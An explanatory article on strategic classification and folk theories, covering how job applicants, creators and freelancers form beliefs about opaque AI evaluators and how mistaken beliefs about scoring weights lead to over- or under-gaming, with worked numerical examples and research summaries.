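# How beliefs about opaque AI evaluators shape the gaming behaviour of those being evaluated

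## What does it mean to game an AI evaluator, and why do beliefs matter?

An AI system now often makes the first assessment of a job application. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications and may give it a score. A high score can lead to an interview, while a score below a set threshold can mean rejection before a human recruiter has looked at the application.

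One applicant in that queue knows that software will score her résumé and cover letter, because the employer has said so, but she knows nothing else about the scoring. She has one free weekend before the deadline, which she could spend reworking the résumé to echo the wording of the advertisement, writing a better letter, or taking a short course in a skill the job requires. Her choice depends on what she believes the software rewards, and she has to guess. Borrowers make similar guesses about credit scores, and video creators make them about recommendation systems.

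Two groups of researchers study such guesses. Computer scientists and economists work on strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects spend money or effort to change their features (the facts a rule uses) and get a better outcome. Sociologists and human-computer interaction researchers collect folk theories, the informal, shared explanations of an algorithm that people form from experience and hearsay.

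### Evaluators, rules and opacity

The evaluator is the AI system that scores or classifies people, together with the organisation that runs it. A person's features are the facts about her that the evaluator uses, and the decision rule is the function that turns those features into a score or a yes-or-no decision.

AI evaluators can reward features that would never occur to an applicant, such as which AI model wrote a cover letter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven AI models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models score them out of ten. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters from the most favoured writer averaged 0.45 points above an evaluator's norm, and letters from the least favoured averaged 0.53 below. The largest advantage shrank to 0.12 once the evaluators also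 had the CV, so the effect in a realistic screen is small. It could still matter near a cutoff. In the worst pairing of models, about two strong candidates in twenty-five lost their place to weaker ones because of the tool that wrote their letter. Stylistic cues, such as readability and closeness to the wording of the job advertisement, explained much of the difference.

An AI evaluator is opaque when the people it evaluates do not know its decision rule. The employer using it can be in the same position. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International sent ten copies of the same CV to ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The copies received different scores, and on Talenteria the gap was large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. The group found little or no explanation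 of how either platform scored CVs. A system that scores the same CV differently on different days has some randomness in its rule, which makes the rule even harder to guess.

Participants in focus groups commissioned by the ICO generally had a limited understanding of how automated recruitment systems work (Revealing Reality, *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*). Some applicants have gone to court to find out more. Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, described a class action against Eightfold, whose AI rates a candidate's fit for a job between zero and five. The plaintiffs say the company should have let them see and correct the information it held about them; Eightfold says the claims have no merit.

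They are arguing over the level of disclosure, meaning how much an evaluator reveals. At the lowest level, the applicant learns only that an AI judges her. An employer can go further and name the criteria that count, such as experience and the quality of the letter, or publish the exact weights, which would let anyone compute a score. It can also give an applicant the reasons for her own result, which may tell her a lot about her case but very little about the overall rule. The law already requires some disclosure. The ICO tells jobseekers that when no real person is involved in a decision, employers must disclose the automation and explain how it works, and that applicants can ask how the system reached its result. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send a notice with the principal reason for the refusal.

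### Gaming, improvement and recourse

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, provides the standard illustration of gaming. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might reasonably use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, which raises the number without improving the child's prospects.

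Gaming means changing what the evaluator sees without changing the quality it is meant to measure, while improvement means changing the quality itself, so that a better outcome is deserved. Our applicant games the screen if she adds phrases from the advertisement to an unchanged work history, and she improves if she learns the skill by taking the course. Gaming need not involve lying. Hardt and colleagues limit the word to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, and *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives the example of a candidate who memorises answers to common interview questions and so looks more qualified than she is.

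Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes gaming from real improvement by cause and effect. Changing a causal feature also changes the person's true quality, as when a borrower pays off old debt. Other features are proxies, which only correlate with quality. A borrower who opens extra credit cards may raise her score without becoming more likely to repay. An evaluator can apply this distinction only with information about which features are causal, and it usually learned its rule from correlations.

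Some changes can resemble both gaming and real improvement. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) gives the example of a video creator who switches to a clickbait title. The title may really make more people want to click, so a platform that promotes the video for that reason has not misjudged its popularity. The platform may still dislike the change because advertisers think less of a site full of clickbait.

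Recourse is a realistic course of action by which a rejected person can obtain a better decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines it more narrowly, as the ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing inputs one can actually change, such as income but not age. A rule that relies on things people cannot change may therefore leave some of them with no recourse, even if the evaluator publishes it in full. For people who do have recourse, Ustun and colleagues propose a list of exact changes that would reverse the refusal. In their made-up example, one listed change is for a borrower with five credit cards to get down to three. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that the person must be able to understand the decision as well as act on it. The wider sense of recourse also includes the right to contest a decision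 and have a human review it, without the applicant changing anything about herself.

Recourse can overlap with either of the other two terms. In that example, closing two credit cards would reverse the refusal, but it may or may not make the borrower a better risk.

### The basic model

Hardt and colleagues modelled the story of the books as a game between two players, Jury, which stands for the evaluator, and Contestant, which stands for everyone being evaluated. Jury moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which labels every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the rule and may then replace a person's true features $x$ with other features $y$, at a cost $c(x, y)$. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits publicly and the other responds.

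The person's best response is the change that gives her the most benefit net of cost, under the rule she believes in. In the published-rule game that is simply $f$, and the formula is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[\,f(y) - c(x, y)\,\big]$$

She presents whichever set of features, including her current one, gives the largest outcome minus the cost of getting there. Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2. A person whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. A person whom it rejects finds the set of features that would pass at the lowest cost and moves to it if that cost is below 2. Otherwise, she keeps her current features and is rejected.

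Jury's payoff is the probability that $f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the right answer about the person as she originally was. The evaluator thus has to decide from the features people present after they have reacted, and its mark depends on the truth from before. A rule that fitted last year's applicants perfectly can do badly this year, since last year's applicants had not yet reacted to it. (The broader study of predictions that change the population they predict goes by the name of performative prediction.)

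Because $h$ depends only on the original features, every change in this model counts as gaming. If our applicant takes the course, learns the skill and passes, her acceptance still counts as an error. Later work relaxed this assumption. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) with introducing people who can genuinely improve.

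### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the formula concrete. Suppose the employer's system marks the résumé and the letter out of 100 and accepts an application if

0.8 × résumé + 0.2 × letter ≥ 60.

Acceptance is worth 250 to the applicant. Her cost is the sum of the squared changes, so each additional point costs more than the last. Raising the résumé by 10 points costs 100, and raising it by 20 costs 400.

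She starts with 50 for the résumé and 60 for the letter, so her score is 40 + 12 = 52, which is 8 short. She could close the gap by adding 10 points to the résumé alone, at a cost of 100, or 40 points to the letter alone, at a cost of 1,600, which is far more than the job is worth to her. It is cheaper to improve both. With squared costs, the cheapest way to gain score is to raise each feature in proportion to its weight, here four résumé points for every letter point. Adding about 9.4 to the résumé and 2.4 to the letter brings her to 60 at a cost of about 94. This leaves her about 156 ahead, so she does it.

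Under a linear rule of this kind, each feature changes by the shortfall times that feature's weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68). The total cost is the shortfall squared divided by 0.68, so an applicant will close a gap of at most about 13 points. Everyone who starts between roughly 47 and 60 ends up at exactly 60, while someone who starts at 44 would face a cost of 376 and gives up.

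The answer depends on the assumption of squared costs. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses linear costs instead, and people then put all their effort into whichever feature raises the score most per unit of cost. With equal unit costs, our applicant would add 10 points to the résumé and leave the letter alone. The linear scoring rule is also a simplification. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) deals with rules for which no such simple formula is available, and a language model that scores a whole résumé has no short list of weights.

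Suppose the employer wants applicants who would have scored at least 60 without any changes. With the cutoff at 60, it also accepts people who started as low as 47. It can correct this by raising the cutoff to 73, since almost exactly those who started at 60 or above will reach it. Hardt and colleagues proved something similar for a broad class of costs, where moving to a new state costs the difference in value between it and the old one, as with the books. For these costs, an evaluator can learn a rule close to the best possible one from ordinary labelled examples, and that rule is a threshold that already allows for gaming. They also showed that, for costs in general, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

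The allowance burdens the applicants the employer wants. One who would score 65 unaided is now 8 points short and has to spend the same 94 to get in.

### The assumption about knowledge

This works only if applicants know the weights and the cutoff. If the employer moves the cutoff to 73 and counts on good candidates to reach it, they have to know it is 73. Hardt and colleagues give Contestant that knowledge because they wanted rules that would hold up under public scrutiny. The convention also came with the Stackelberg game, in which the first player announces its move. Podimata calls full knowledge a useful assumption but "far from the truth" in practice, and finds that no model of partial knowledge has yet become standard. According to *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), most studies of how people respond to such systems still assume full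 information on both sides.

When people don't know the evaluator's rule, the formula needs a second symbol. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) keeps $f$ for the rule the evaluator uses and writes $\hat{f}$ for the perceived rule, which is the rule a person believes the evaluator uses, whether or not it does. Our applicant now plans her weekend by maximising $\hat{f}(y) - c(x, y)$, but the employer's system applies $f$ to whatever she sends in, so the true rule determines her result.

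## Where do people's beliefs about an unseen evaluator come from?

Most of what researchers know about how people form a perceived rule comes from social media, where an algorithm scores each post to decide how many people see it. Someone who posts a photo is in much the same position as the applicant with one free weekend. Both know what they submitted and how it fared, and have to guess the rule that connects the two.

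Some people don't know there is a rule to guess. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them how the News Feed algorithm changed their feeds. Their tool, FeedVis, put each person's feed next to everything their friends had posted, so users could see which posts Facebook had left out. Fewer than half of the users had known that an algorithm was involved, according to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

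The researchers collected ten folk theories from these interviews. Some were specific, such as that Facebook shows you more of the friends you interact with, that posts with many likes and comments reach more people, or that attaching a photo cuts a post's reach. Others gave people little to act on. One user supposed that Facebook picked about a fifth of a friend's posts at random, and a few thought the system was all-seeing and beyond understanding. When asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants drew on only two of the theories, the one about interacting with friends and one about using the settings. Eight of the 40 could think of nothing to do. "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" said one woman who wanted to see her cousin's posts. The 40 were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for all Facebook users.

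### One's own results

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how they thought Facebook, Twitter or Instagram chose who saw their posts, and what they based this on. Nearly all (89%) relied at least partly on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with news articles or what friends had told them.

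A student who had recently moved from India was searching Instagram for a soccer tournament and noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags. The student concluded that hashtags drove distribution, began adding them to posts, and got more attention from the intended audience. An exchange student noticed that Instagram did not favour posts from friends in the United States over those from friends in Singapore, and inferred that location probably didn't count. Another participant had seen a button for hiding similar content and took it as proof that Facebook used the content of posts. DeVito and colleagues call a theory "good enough" if it helps a person reach their goals, whether or not it is correct.

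Job applicants get much less feedback than people who post every day and see a count of likes each time. An applicant usually gets a yes, a no or silence. Under the worked example's rule, which accepts a score of 60, applications scoring 59 and 20 get the same rejection. If an applicant rewrites both her CV and her cover letter and then gets an interview, she can't tell which of them helped. And if the system gives identical CVs different scores, as Privacy International found on two platforms, she may credit a change that did nothing.

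### Other people's results

Comparing notes with peers solves part of this problem. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online between 2015 and 2018, attended vlogging events, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents. Most of the vloggers she interviewed lived off their videos, so losing visibility meant losing income. She calls the theories they developed and shared about YouTube's recommendations "algorithmic gossip".

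One of them, Astrid, described how YouTubers message each other to ask whether they too are having a terrible week. The question is a good one. If everybody's views have fallen, YouTube has probably changed something, and if only hers have, the likelier cause is her latest video. Some vloggers went further and collected data. When many suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the inbox where subscribers find new videos, one polled her followers about whether her video had appeared there. Another asked fans on Twitter for screenshots of their inboxes and got 41 pictures back, some of them on quite different subjects. (Formal models of strategic classification have a tidier version of this, in which people learn a rule from a sample of other people's results.)

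Not all creators have access to the same gossip. Established vloggers had closed Facebook groups with entry requirements. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, circulated a log of suspected platform changes to its members, who paid between $75 and $500 a year, and several of Bishop's interviewees couldn't afford it. Creators also get theories from self-styled experts, and Bishop (2020), in *Algorithmic experts*, studied those who make a career of selling theories of YouTube visibility. These experts do well when creators find a theory convincing, and hardly anyone outside YouTube can check whether it is true.

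YouTube gave some official hints, but vloggers could do little with them. In one of its training videos for creators, the narrator explains that you get the algorithm to like your videos by getting the audience to like them. More precise claims came second-hand. In a public exchange on Twitter, one vlogger reassured another that, according to something in YouTube's "playbook", the algorithm rewarded fifteen minutes of new video a week, so everyone following the conversation could pick up a number that sounded official.

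Peer evidence also has a bias that gossip can't remove, because people mostly see results that the evaluator has already favoured. Melanie, a successful vlogger, began with beauty videos although she had other interests. Friends had told her that beauty videos did well, and the videos by women that she came across on YouTube seemed to confirm it. She couldn't see the videos that YouTube had not promoted. Advice from people who got the job is biased in the same way.

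Professionals pass on unreliable stories too. In *Four Theses on Algorithmic Folklore*, de Seta (2026) retells a story popular with AI researchers about an army neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story has circulated in dozens of versions since at least 1992, but it very probably never happened. De Seta thinks it survives because it is a useful warning.

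### General ideas about algorithms

Some beliefs form before people have any experience of the system. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported, wrongly, that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one sorted by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days of the protest, sorted about 10,000 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Nobody had used the new timeline, so the theories in these tweets were only expectations.

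About 23% of the hand-sorted tweets contained a theory. Of those, 31% named a basis on which the algorithm would choose, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own interests. The rest treated the algorithm as an outside force that would spoil the timeline, or assumed that it would work like Facebook's. Tweets are short, and people give more detailed theories when asked in interviews. Still, many people seem to start with a general attitude to algorithms and add the mechanism later if they need one.

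These general ideas often take the form of a metaphor or a character. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from samples of about 1,500 to 3,400 people and grouped them statistically into a smaller number of theories. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* (2025) describes new YouTubers on Reddit who attribute human qualities to the algorithm, and other newcomers who correct them and tell them to think about the quality of their videos. Job applicants may similarly assume that an AI recruiter, being a computer, will prefer analytical people.

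### Why some people experiment and others hold back

Testing a theory about how an evaluator works can be risky for the person being evaluated. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform that scored them with an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. He joined the platform undercover, interviewed freelancers and the clients who hired them, and read the company's messages and discussion forums, according to the summary in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. Freelancers were very anxious that their scores might fall for no reason they could see, especially those whose scores had fallen before and those who depended on the platform for income.

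Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Rahman found that the response varied with how well the freelancer was doing, how much she depended on the platform, and whether her score had already dropped.

Whether freelancers experiment to find out how they are scored probably depends largely on what they risk by doing so. A freelancer can learn whether, say, short contracts help her score only by taking some and putting the score at risk. If her score is high, she has more to lose than to gain, so it makes sense for her to turn down unfamiliar clients and change nothing. If her score has just fallen and she needs the work to pay her rent, doing nothing is risky too, and she has more reason to try things. A freelancer with other sources of work can do less on the platform.

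Someone who avoids every doubtful action never finds out which of them were harmless, so her theory of the evaluator can stay wrong for years. Experimenting doesn't guarantee a better theory either, since the platform can change the criteria. Rahman describes the "invisible cage" of his title as a form of control in which people can't predict the criteria for success or the changes to them.

### What job seekers believe about AI screening

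Armstrong and Metaxa (2025), in *Navigating Automated Hiring*, surveyed 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia. Most had heard of online coding tests (95%), automated résumé readers (88%) and automated video interviews (87%). But 77% did not know how employers used their data, and 83% had received no feedback from the hiring algorithms. With little feedback to learn from, they turned to online resources (81%), recent applicants (63%) and friends inside companies (51%).

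Their strategies reflect these sources. Sixty-nine percent had practised for coding tests, 42% had added keywords from the job description to their résumés, and 26% had put a résumé through a scanner to see how software would read it. Half had applied to more than 20 companies. Unlike adding keywords, practising can also make someone a better programmer.

None of these strategies was significantly related to having received a job offer. The only significant factors were family income and the share of applications that came with a referral from someone at the company. Armstrong and Metaxa counted offers, which come at the end of a long process, so keywords could still have helped students past the first screen. The comparison also covered only part of the sample, because 148 of the students were not applying for jobs and many did not report their family's income. Some may have received offers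 after the survey. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a student's chances depend mainly on her theory of the software, since a referral can let an applicant bypass the software.

In *Divergent Perceptions of AI in Hiring*, Moradzadeh and Fichman (2026) compared the views of job seekers, HR staff and developers. They ran a topic model over 5,000 comments from three Reddit forums, r/jobs, r/recruitinghell and r/programming, and read 250 comments closely. Job seekers were exhausted and deeply distrustful, and some described using generative AI to get past automated screening. HR staff weighed efficiency against ethical discomfort, while developers' scepticism was more practical. People choose to post on such forums, often because something has gone wrong, so the comments are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

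### How accurate are the beliefs?

Researchers can rarely tell whether a folk theory is right, because they don't know the evaluator's rule either. In a few cases someone has been able to check.

The Facebook users who thought that reactions helped a post to spread were partly right. *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes internal documents showing that Facebook at first gave extra weight to newer reactions such as "Wow", "Sad" and "Angry". Its own research then found that this was filling feeds with misinformation and clickbait, and the company began to demote such posts. After that change, a user who had worked out that angry posts spread further would still have been right that angry reactions affected a post's reach, but wrong about the direction of the effect.

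RTÉ's *How to game your job application to beat HR's AI machine* (2026) recounts two tests of interview software by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, from her book *The Algorithm*. In one video interview, she answered every question by repeating "I love teamwork" and got a high score. In the other test, she spoke only German while interviewing for an English-language job, and the software rated her 73% qualified. These products plainly did not understand what she said, though many applicants assume that such systems do.

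Two tests of two products can't show what the software did reward, or how newer tools behave, but they do count against a lot of confident advice. The same RTÉ article then recommends short, structured answers with concrete examples for AI interviews. That is sensible enough for a human listener, but it doesn't follow from a test in which one repeated sentence did well.

The belief that keywords matter has better support. Pagan and colleagues found score gaps between cover letters, and closeness to the advertisement's wording was one of the cues behind them. A related trick is to paste the job description into a CV in white text, which software can read but people can't see. Applicants who do this are right about the software but overlook how employers may respond. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 applications a year and rejects the candidates it catches.

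People can get good results from a wrong theory. Quartz cites a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some think a thermostat works like a valve, so that turning it further makes more heat flow. A thermostat is actually a switch that turns the heat on and off around a set temperature, yet people who held the valve theory sometimes used less energy. So an applicant's success or failure is weak evidence of whether her theory about the evaluator is true.

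### From a folk theory to a perceived rule

Using a folk theory in the model of strategic classification requires turning it into a function $\hat{f}$ that specifies which features count, in which direction and how much, and where the threshold lies. The theories people report usually specify only some of these.

| Belief | Feature | Direction | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CV should share 80 to 90% of the advertisement's keywords (RTÉ) | Keyword overlap | Up, but copying everything can count against you | Not stated | About 80% |
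| YouTube rewards 15 minutes of video a week (a vlogger in Bishop) | Minutes uploaded | Up | Not stated | 15 minutes |
| Hashtags drive distribution on Instagram (a student in DeVito and colleagues) | Hashtags | Up | The largest | None |
| Photos cut a post's reach (a user in Eslami and colleagues) | Attached photo or video | Down | Not stated | None |

People can often rank the factors an evaluator uses even when they can't say how much each one counts. DeVito and colleagues gave each participant cards listing the factors that participant had mentioned, and asked them to arrange the cards to show how they thought the platform used those factors. Most produced a ranked list or a simple flowchart.

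Two people with the same folk theory of an evaluator could respond to it quite differently, because ranking the criteria does not fix their weights. Suppose our applicant believes that keywords matter most, then layout, then the letter. Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 fit that belief, and so do weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With the squared costs of the worked example, her changes are proportional to the weights, so for every 10 letter points she would add 16 keyword points under the first set and 300 under the second. The threshold matters just as much, because it determines whether she is close enough to try at all.

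She may also be unsure of her theory. DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of their participants' theories to be malleable, meaning that people revised them readily when they saw new cards, and 29% to be rigid. One participant tripled the number of factors in the model after seeing what other people had suggested. The natural way to represent such a person is with several candidate rules $\hat{f}_k$ and a probability $p_k$ for each. She then chooses the features $y$ that maximise

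$$\sum_k p_k\,\hat{f}_k(y) - c(x, y)$$

A person with a rigid theory puts nearly all the probability on one rule, so new evidence will hardly move her.

This function can't represent everything people believe. One of DeVito and colleagues' participants thought that Instagram favoured celebrities because it made money from them. The perceived rule would include the effect of celebrity status on a post's rank but not the reason for it, which lets a user guess how the rule will change, for example if Instagram finds a new source of income. One vlogger in Bishop's study also had a belief about a company's intentions. She believed that YouTube could put channels on a list to be promoted, and that it had done so with hers.

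Beliefs about fairness are also lost when they are translated into a perceived rule. Bucher (2016) interviewed 25 Facebook users and defined the "algorithmic imaginary" to include people's ideas of what algorithms should be, as well as what they are and how they function. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger in Bishop's study, argued that YouTube's recommendations favoured white creators and kept sending their viewers to similar creators. She couldn't prove it, though Bishop cites several academic studies that point the same way. As a perceived rule, her belief becomes a weight on a feature she can't change, so the best-response formula gives her no way to respond. In practice, she made videos telling her audience that the system was unfair.

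## What happens when people optimise against the wrong rule?

A job applicant who is wrong about how the screening software works can still plan sensibly, by estimating how far she is from getting an interview and working on whatever she thinks will close the gap. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) analyses what happens when people plan this way but misjudge how much each feature counts.

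### Misperceived weights

In their model, a firm computes a weighted sum of a person's features and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold $\tau$. The true weights $\theta$ sum to one, and the person believes the weights are $w$. She therefore aims for features $y$ with $w \cdot y \ge \tau$, while the firm checks whether $\theta \cdot y \ge \tau$. She knows the threshold, her own features and the cost of every change, so she can be wrong only about the weights.

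The authors treat the mistake as a cognitive bias. The firm may have published the weights, and people still misjudge them. As one possible form of the bias they borrow a function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 to describe how people misjudge probabilities:

$$p(z) = \exp\big(-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}\big)$$

People perceive the weights accurately when $\gamma = 1$. As $\gamma$ falls, they overestimate small weights and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about 0.37. With two features, they perceive the larger weight $\theta_1$ as $p(\theta_1)$ and assign the remaining weight to the other feature. At $\gamma = 0.5$, someone facing true weights of 0.8 and 0.2 perceives roughly 0.62 and 0.38.

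With more features, the perceived weights depend on the order in which the features are listed, because each one is the increase in $p$ as that feature's true weight joins the running total. At $\gamma = 0.5$, four features with true weights of 0.25 each have perceived weights of about 0.31, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.42. Equally important hiring criteria have no natural order, unlike the prizes in a gamble, which can be ranked from best to worst. However, most of the results hold for any $w$, including one that comes from a folk theory and is unrelated to the true weights.

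### How people respond to the wrong weights

Suppose costs are squared, as in the worked example. The person looks for the cheapest point at which she thinks she would just pass, which means the closest $y$ with $w \cdot y = \tau$. The shortest route to that line runs at right angles to it, and that is the direction of $w$ itself. So $y = x + \lambda w$ for some number $\lambda$. Putting this into $w \cdot y = \tau$ gives $w \cdot x + \lambda \|w\|^2 = \tau$, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Solving for $\lambda$ gives her response:

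$$x' = x + \frac{\tau - w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The change costs her $(\tau - w \cdot x)^2 / \|w\|^2$. She makes it if she thinks she is below the threshold and the cost is no more than acceptance is worth to her. Ebrahimi and colleagues also give people a fixed budget, but here the value of the job sets the limit. If $w = \theta$, she responds as someone who knows the rule would.

The employer's screen from the worked example accepts an application if 0.8 × résumé + 0.2 × letter is at least 60, and acceptance is worth 250. Suppose all the applicants believe the two documents count equally, at 0.5 each. That would be an extreme case of Prelec's distortion, with a $\gamma$ of about 0.24, but it is a natural guess for someone who has heard only that both documents matter. An applicant with this belief raises each document's score by her whole perceived shortfall. This costs her twice the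 square of the shortfall, so she gives up if she thinks she is more than about 11 points short.

Adding the same number of points to both documents raises the true score by that number too, since the true weights sum to one. But she has misjudged her starting point by 0.3 points for every point of difference between her two documents. Anyone who makes the effort therefore ends with a true score of

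60 + 0.3 × (résumé − letter).

She gets in only if her résumé is at least as good as her letter.

### The six errors

A person can be above the threshold, within reach of it or too far below it, and she can believe she is in any of these three positions. Some mismatches do no harm. For example, someone with no chance of passing who thinks she has already passed does nothing, which is the right decision. The other mismatches produce the six kinds of error that Ebrahimi and colleagues identify, and the table gives an example applicant for each.

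| Error | Start (résumé, letter) | Believed score | True score | What she does | Final true score | Cost if she knew the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoots | (50, 60) | 55 | 52 | Adds 5 to each, pays 50 | 57, fails | 94 |
| Overshoots | (60, 40) | 50 | 56 | Adds 10 to each, pays 200 | 66, passes | 23.5 |
| Makes a needless effort | (65, 45) | 55 | 61 | Adds 5 to each, pays 50 | 66, passes | 0 |
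| Wrongly feels safe | (50, 75) | 62.5 | 55 | Nothing | 55, fails | 36.8 |
| Gives up too soon | (65, 30) | 47.5 | 58 | Nothing, as success seems to cost 312.5 | 58, fails | 5.9 |
| Tries in vain | (38, 78) | 58 | 46 | Adds 2 to each, pays 8 | 48, fails | 288, more than the job is worth |

Applicants whose letters are better than their résumés are too optimistic. One does too little, one does nothing, and one tries to get in when that is impossible. Applicants with better résumés are too pessimistic, so they do more than necessary, make changes when none are needed, or give up. The applicant at (65, 30) missed out by two points and could have got in at a cost of 5.9.

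Most of the damage in this example comes from misjudging the distance to the threshold, and relatively little from dividing effort badly. For the same effort, an even split gains 86% as many points as the best split. If the applicant at (50, 60) had known she was 8 points short and still split her effort evenly, she would have added 8 points to each document, using 128 units of effort, and got in.

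This may help explain a result about AI models, which applicants can now ask for advice on what to improve. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loans. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, how each person should divide her effort, without telling the models the decision rule. The models spread effort more evenly across features than the theoretical best response does, rather like someone who believes the features have equal weights. Yet in most settings the average gain in score was similar to the theoretical one, and GPT-5's gain was higher in two. But the average doesn't show how many people would have stopped just short of a threshold.

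Dividing effort badly does much more harm under linear costs, since people then work on only one feature. An applicant at (50, 60) who believes the weights are 0.45 and 0.55 would put all her effort into the letter, raising it by 8.2 points but her true score by only 1.6. If she believed they were 0.55 and 0.45, she would correctly work only on the résumé. Under linear costs, a correct ranking of the features is enough to choose the right one, although she can still misjudge how much effort to make. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same six kinds of error under these costs.

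### Which features get too much effort

Their first proposition links the mistake about the weights to the mistake about the distance. Distance here means the shortfall divided by the length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$ or $\|\theta\|$.

- People who think the threshold is closer than it is put too little effort into the features whose importance they underestimate. The applicant at (50, 60) added 5 points to her résumé, when the best response was 9.4.
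- People who think it is further away than it is put too much into the features whose importance they overestimate. The applicant at (60, 40) added 10 points to her letter, when 1.2 would have done.
- Under Prelec's function, people who think the threshold is much further away than it is also put too much into the most important feature, even though they underestimate its weight. The same thing happens to the applicant at (60, 40) under equal weights. She added 10 points to her résumé and needed 4.7.

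Working hard on a résumé doesn't show that an applicant knows how much résumés count. She may just think she is far from qualifying.

The proposition is right for two features but can fail for three or more. The paper's formula for the best response omits a division by the length of the weight vector, which matters here, although a later proof in the paper includes it. Suppose the true weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a person believes they are 0.35, 0.29 and 0.36, slightly underestimating the middle feature's weight. If both thresholds are at a distance of 10, the proposition implies that she will put too little into that feature, but she adds 5.0 points where 4.4 would be best. This happens because her response depends on each weight relative to all the others, and her other two beliefs are further off.

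A user study in the same paper found that people often put too little effort into the most important feature, even when they could see the weights.

### Why an evaluator can do worse against mistaken people

The paper's second proposition shows that whether an employer prefers applicants who are bad at gaming depends on who the bad gamers are.

Under a fixed rule, an applicant who gets in despite mistaken beliefs about the weights would also have got in if she had known the rule, because she could have done the same thing or something easier. These mistakes can therefore only shrink the group that gets in, and whether the employer gains or loses depends on which applicants it loses. Suppose the applicant at (50, 60) would be good at the job and the one at (60, 40) would not, which is possible because scores measure quality imperfectly. If both know the rule, both get in. If both believe the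 weights are equal, the good applicant does too little and fails, while the bad one does more than necessary and passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues give the firm a gain for every qualified person it accepts and a loss for every unqualified one. They then look at the people who would have gamed their way in with correct beliefs but fail with mistaken ones. If the unqualified people in this group outweigh the qualified ones, the firm does better when people are mistaken. If the qualified outweigh the unqualified, it does worse. (The paper prints these two conditions the wrong way round, but its proof and its commentary support this version.)

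The same mistake can therefore help one employer and hurt another. Suppose, as before, that the employer wants the people who would have scored at least 60 without any changes. If it sets the cutoff at 60, only people it doesn't want need to game, so it benefits when their attempts fail. If it has raised the cutoff to 73 to allow for gaming, it relies on good applicants to game their way up to 73, and it loses those whose attempts fail.

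Two such applicants start at (60, 80) and (70, 40). Both have true scores of 64, below the cutoff of 73, and if they knew the rule, each would get in with an effort of about 119. Instead, they believe the weights are equal. The first thinks she has 70 and adds 3 points to each document, which raises her true score to only 67, so the screen rejects her. The second thinks she has 55, 18 short of the cutoff, and gives up. The employer loses both and gains nothing, because the cutoff was already keeping out nearly everyone it didn't want.

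*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that stricter cutoffs meant to counter gaming help institutions at the expense of the people they judge. When those people are mistaken about the rule, a stricter cutoff can harm the institution too.

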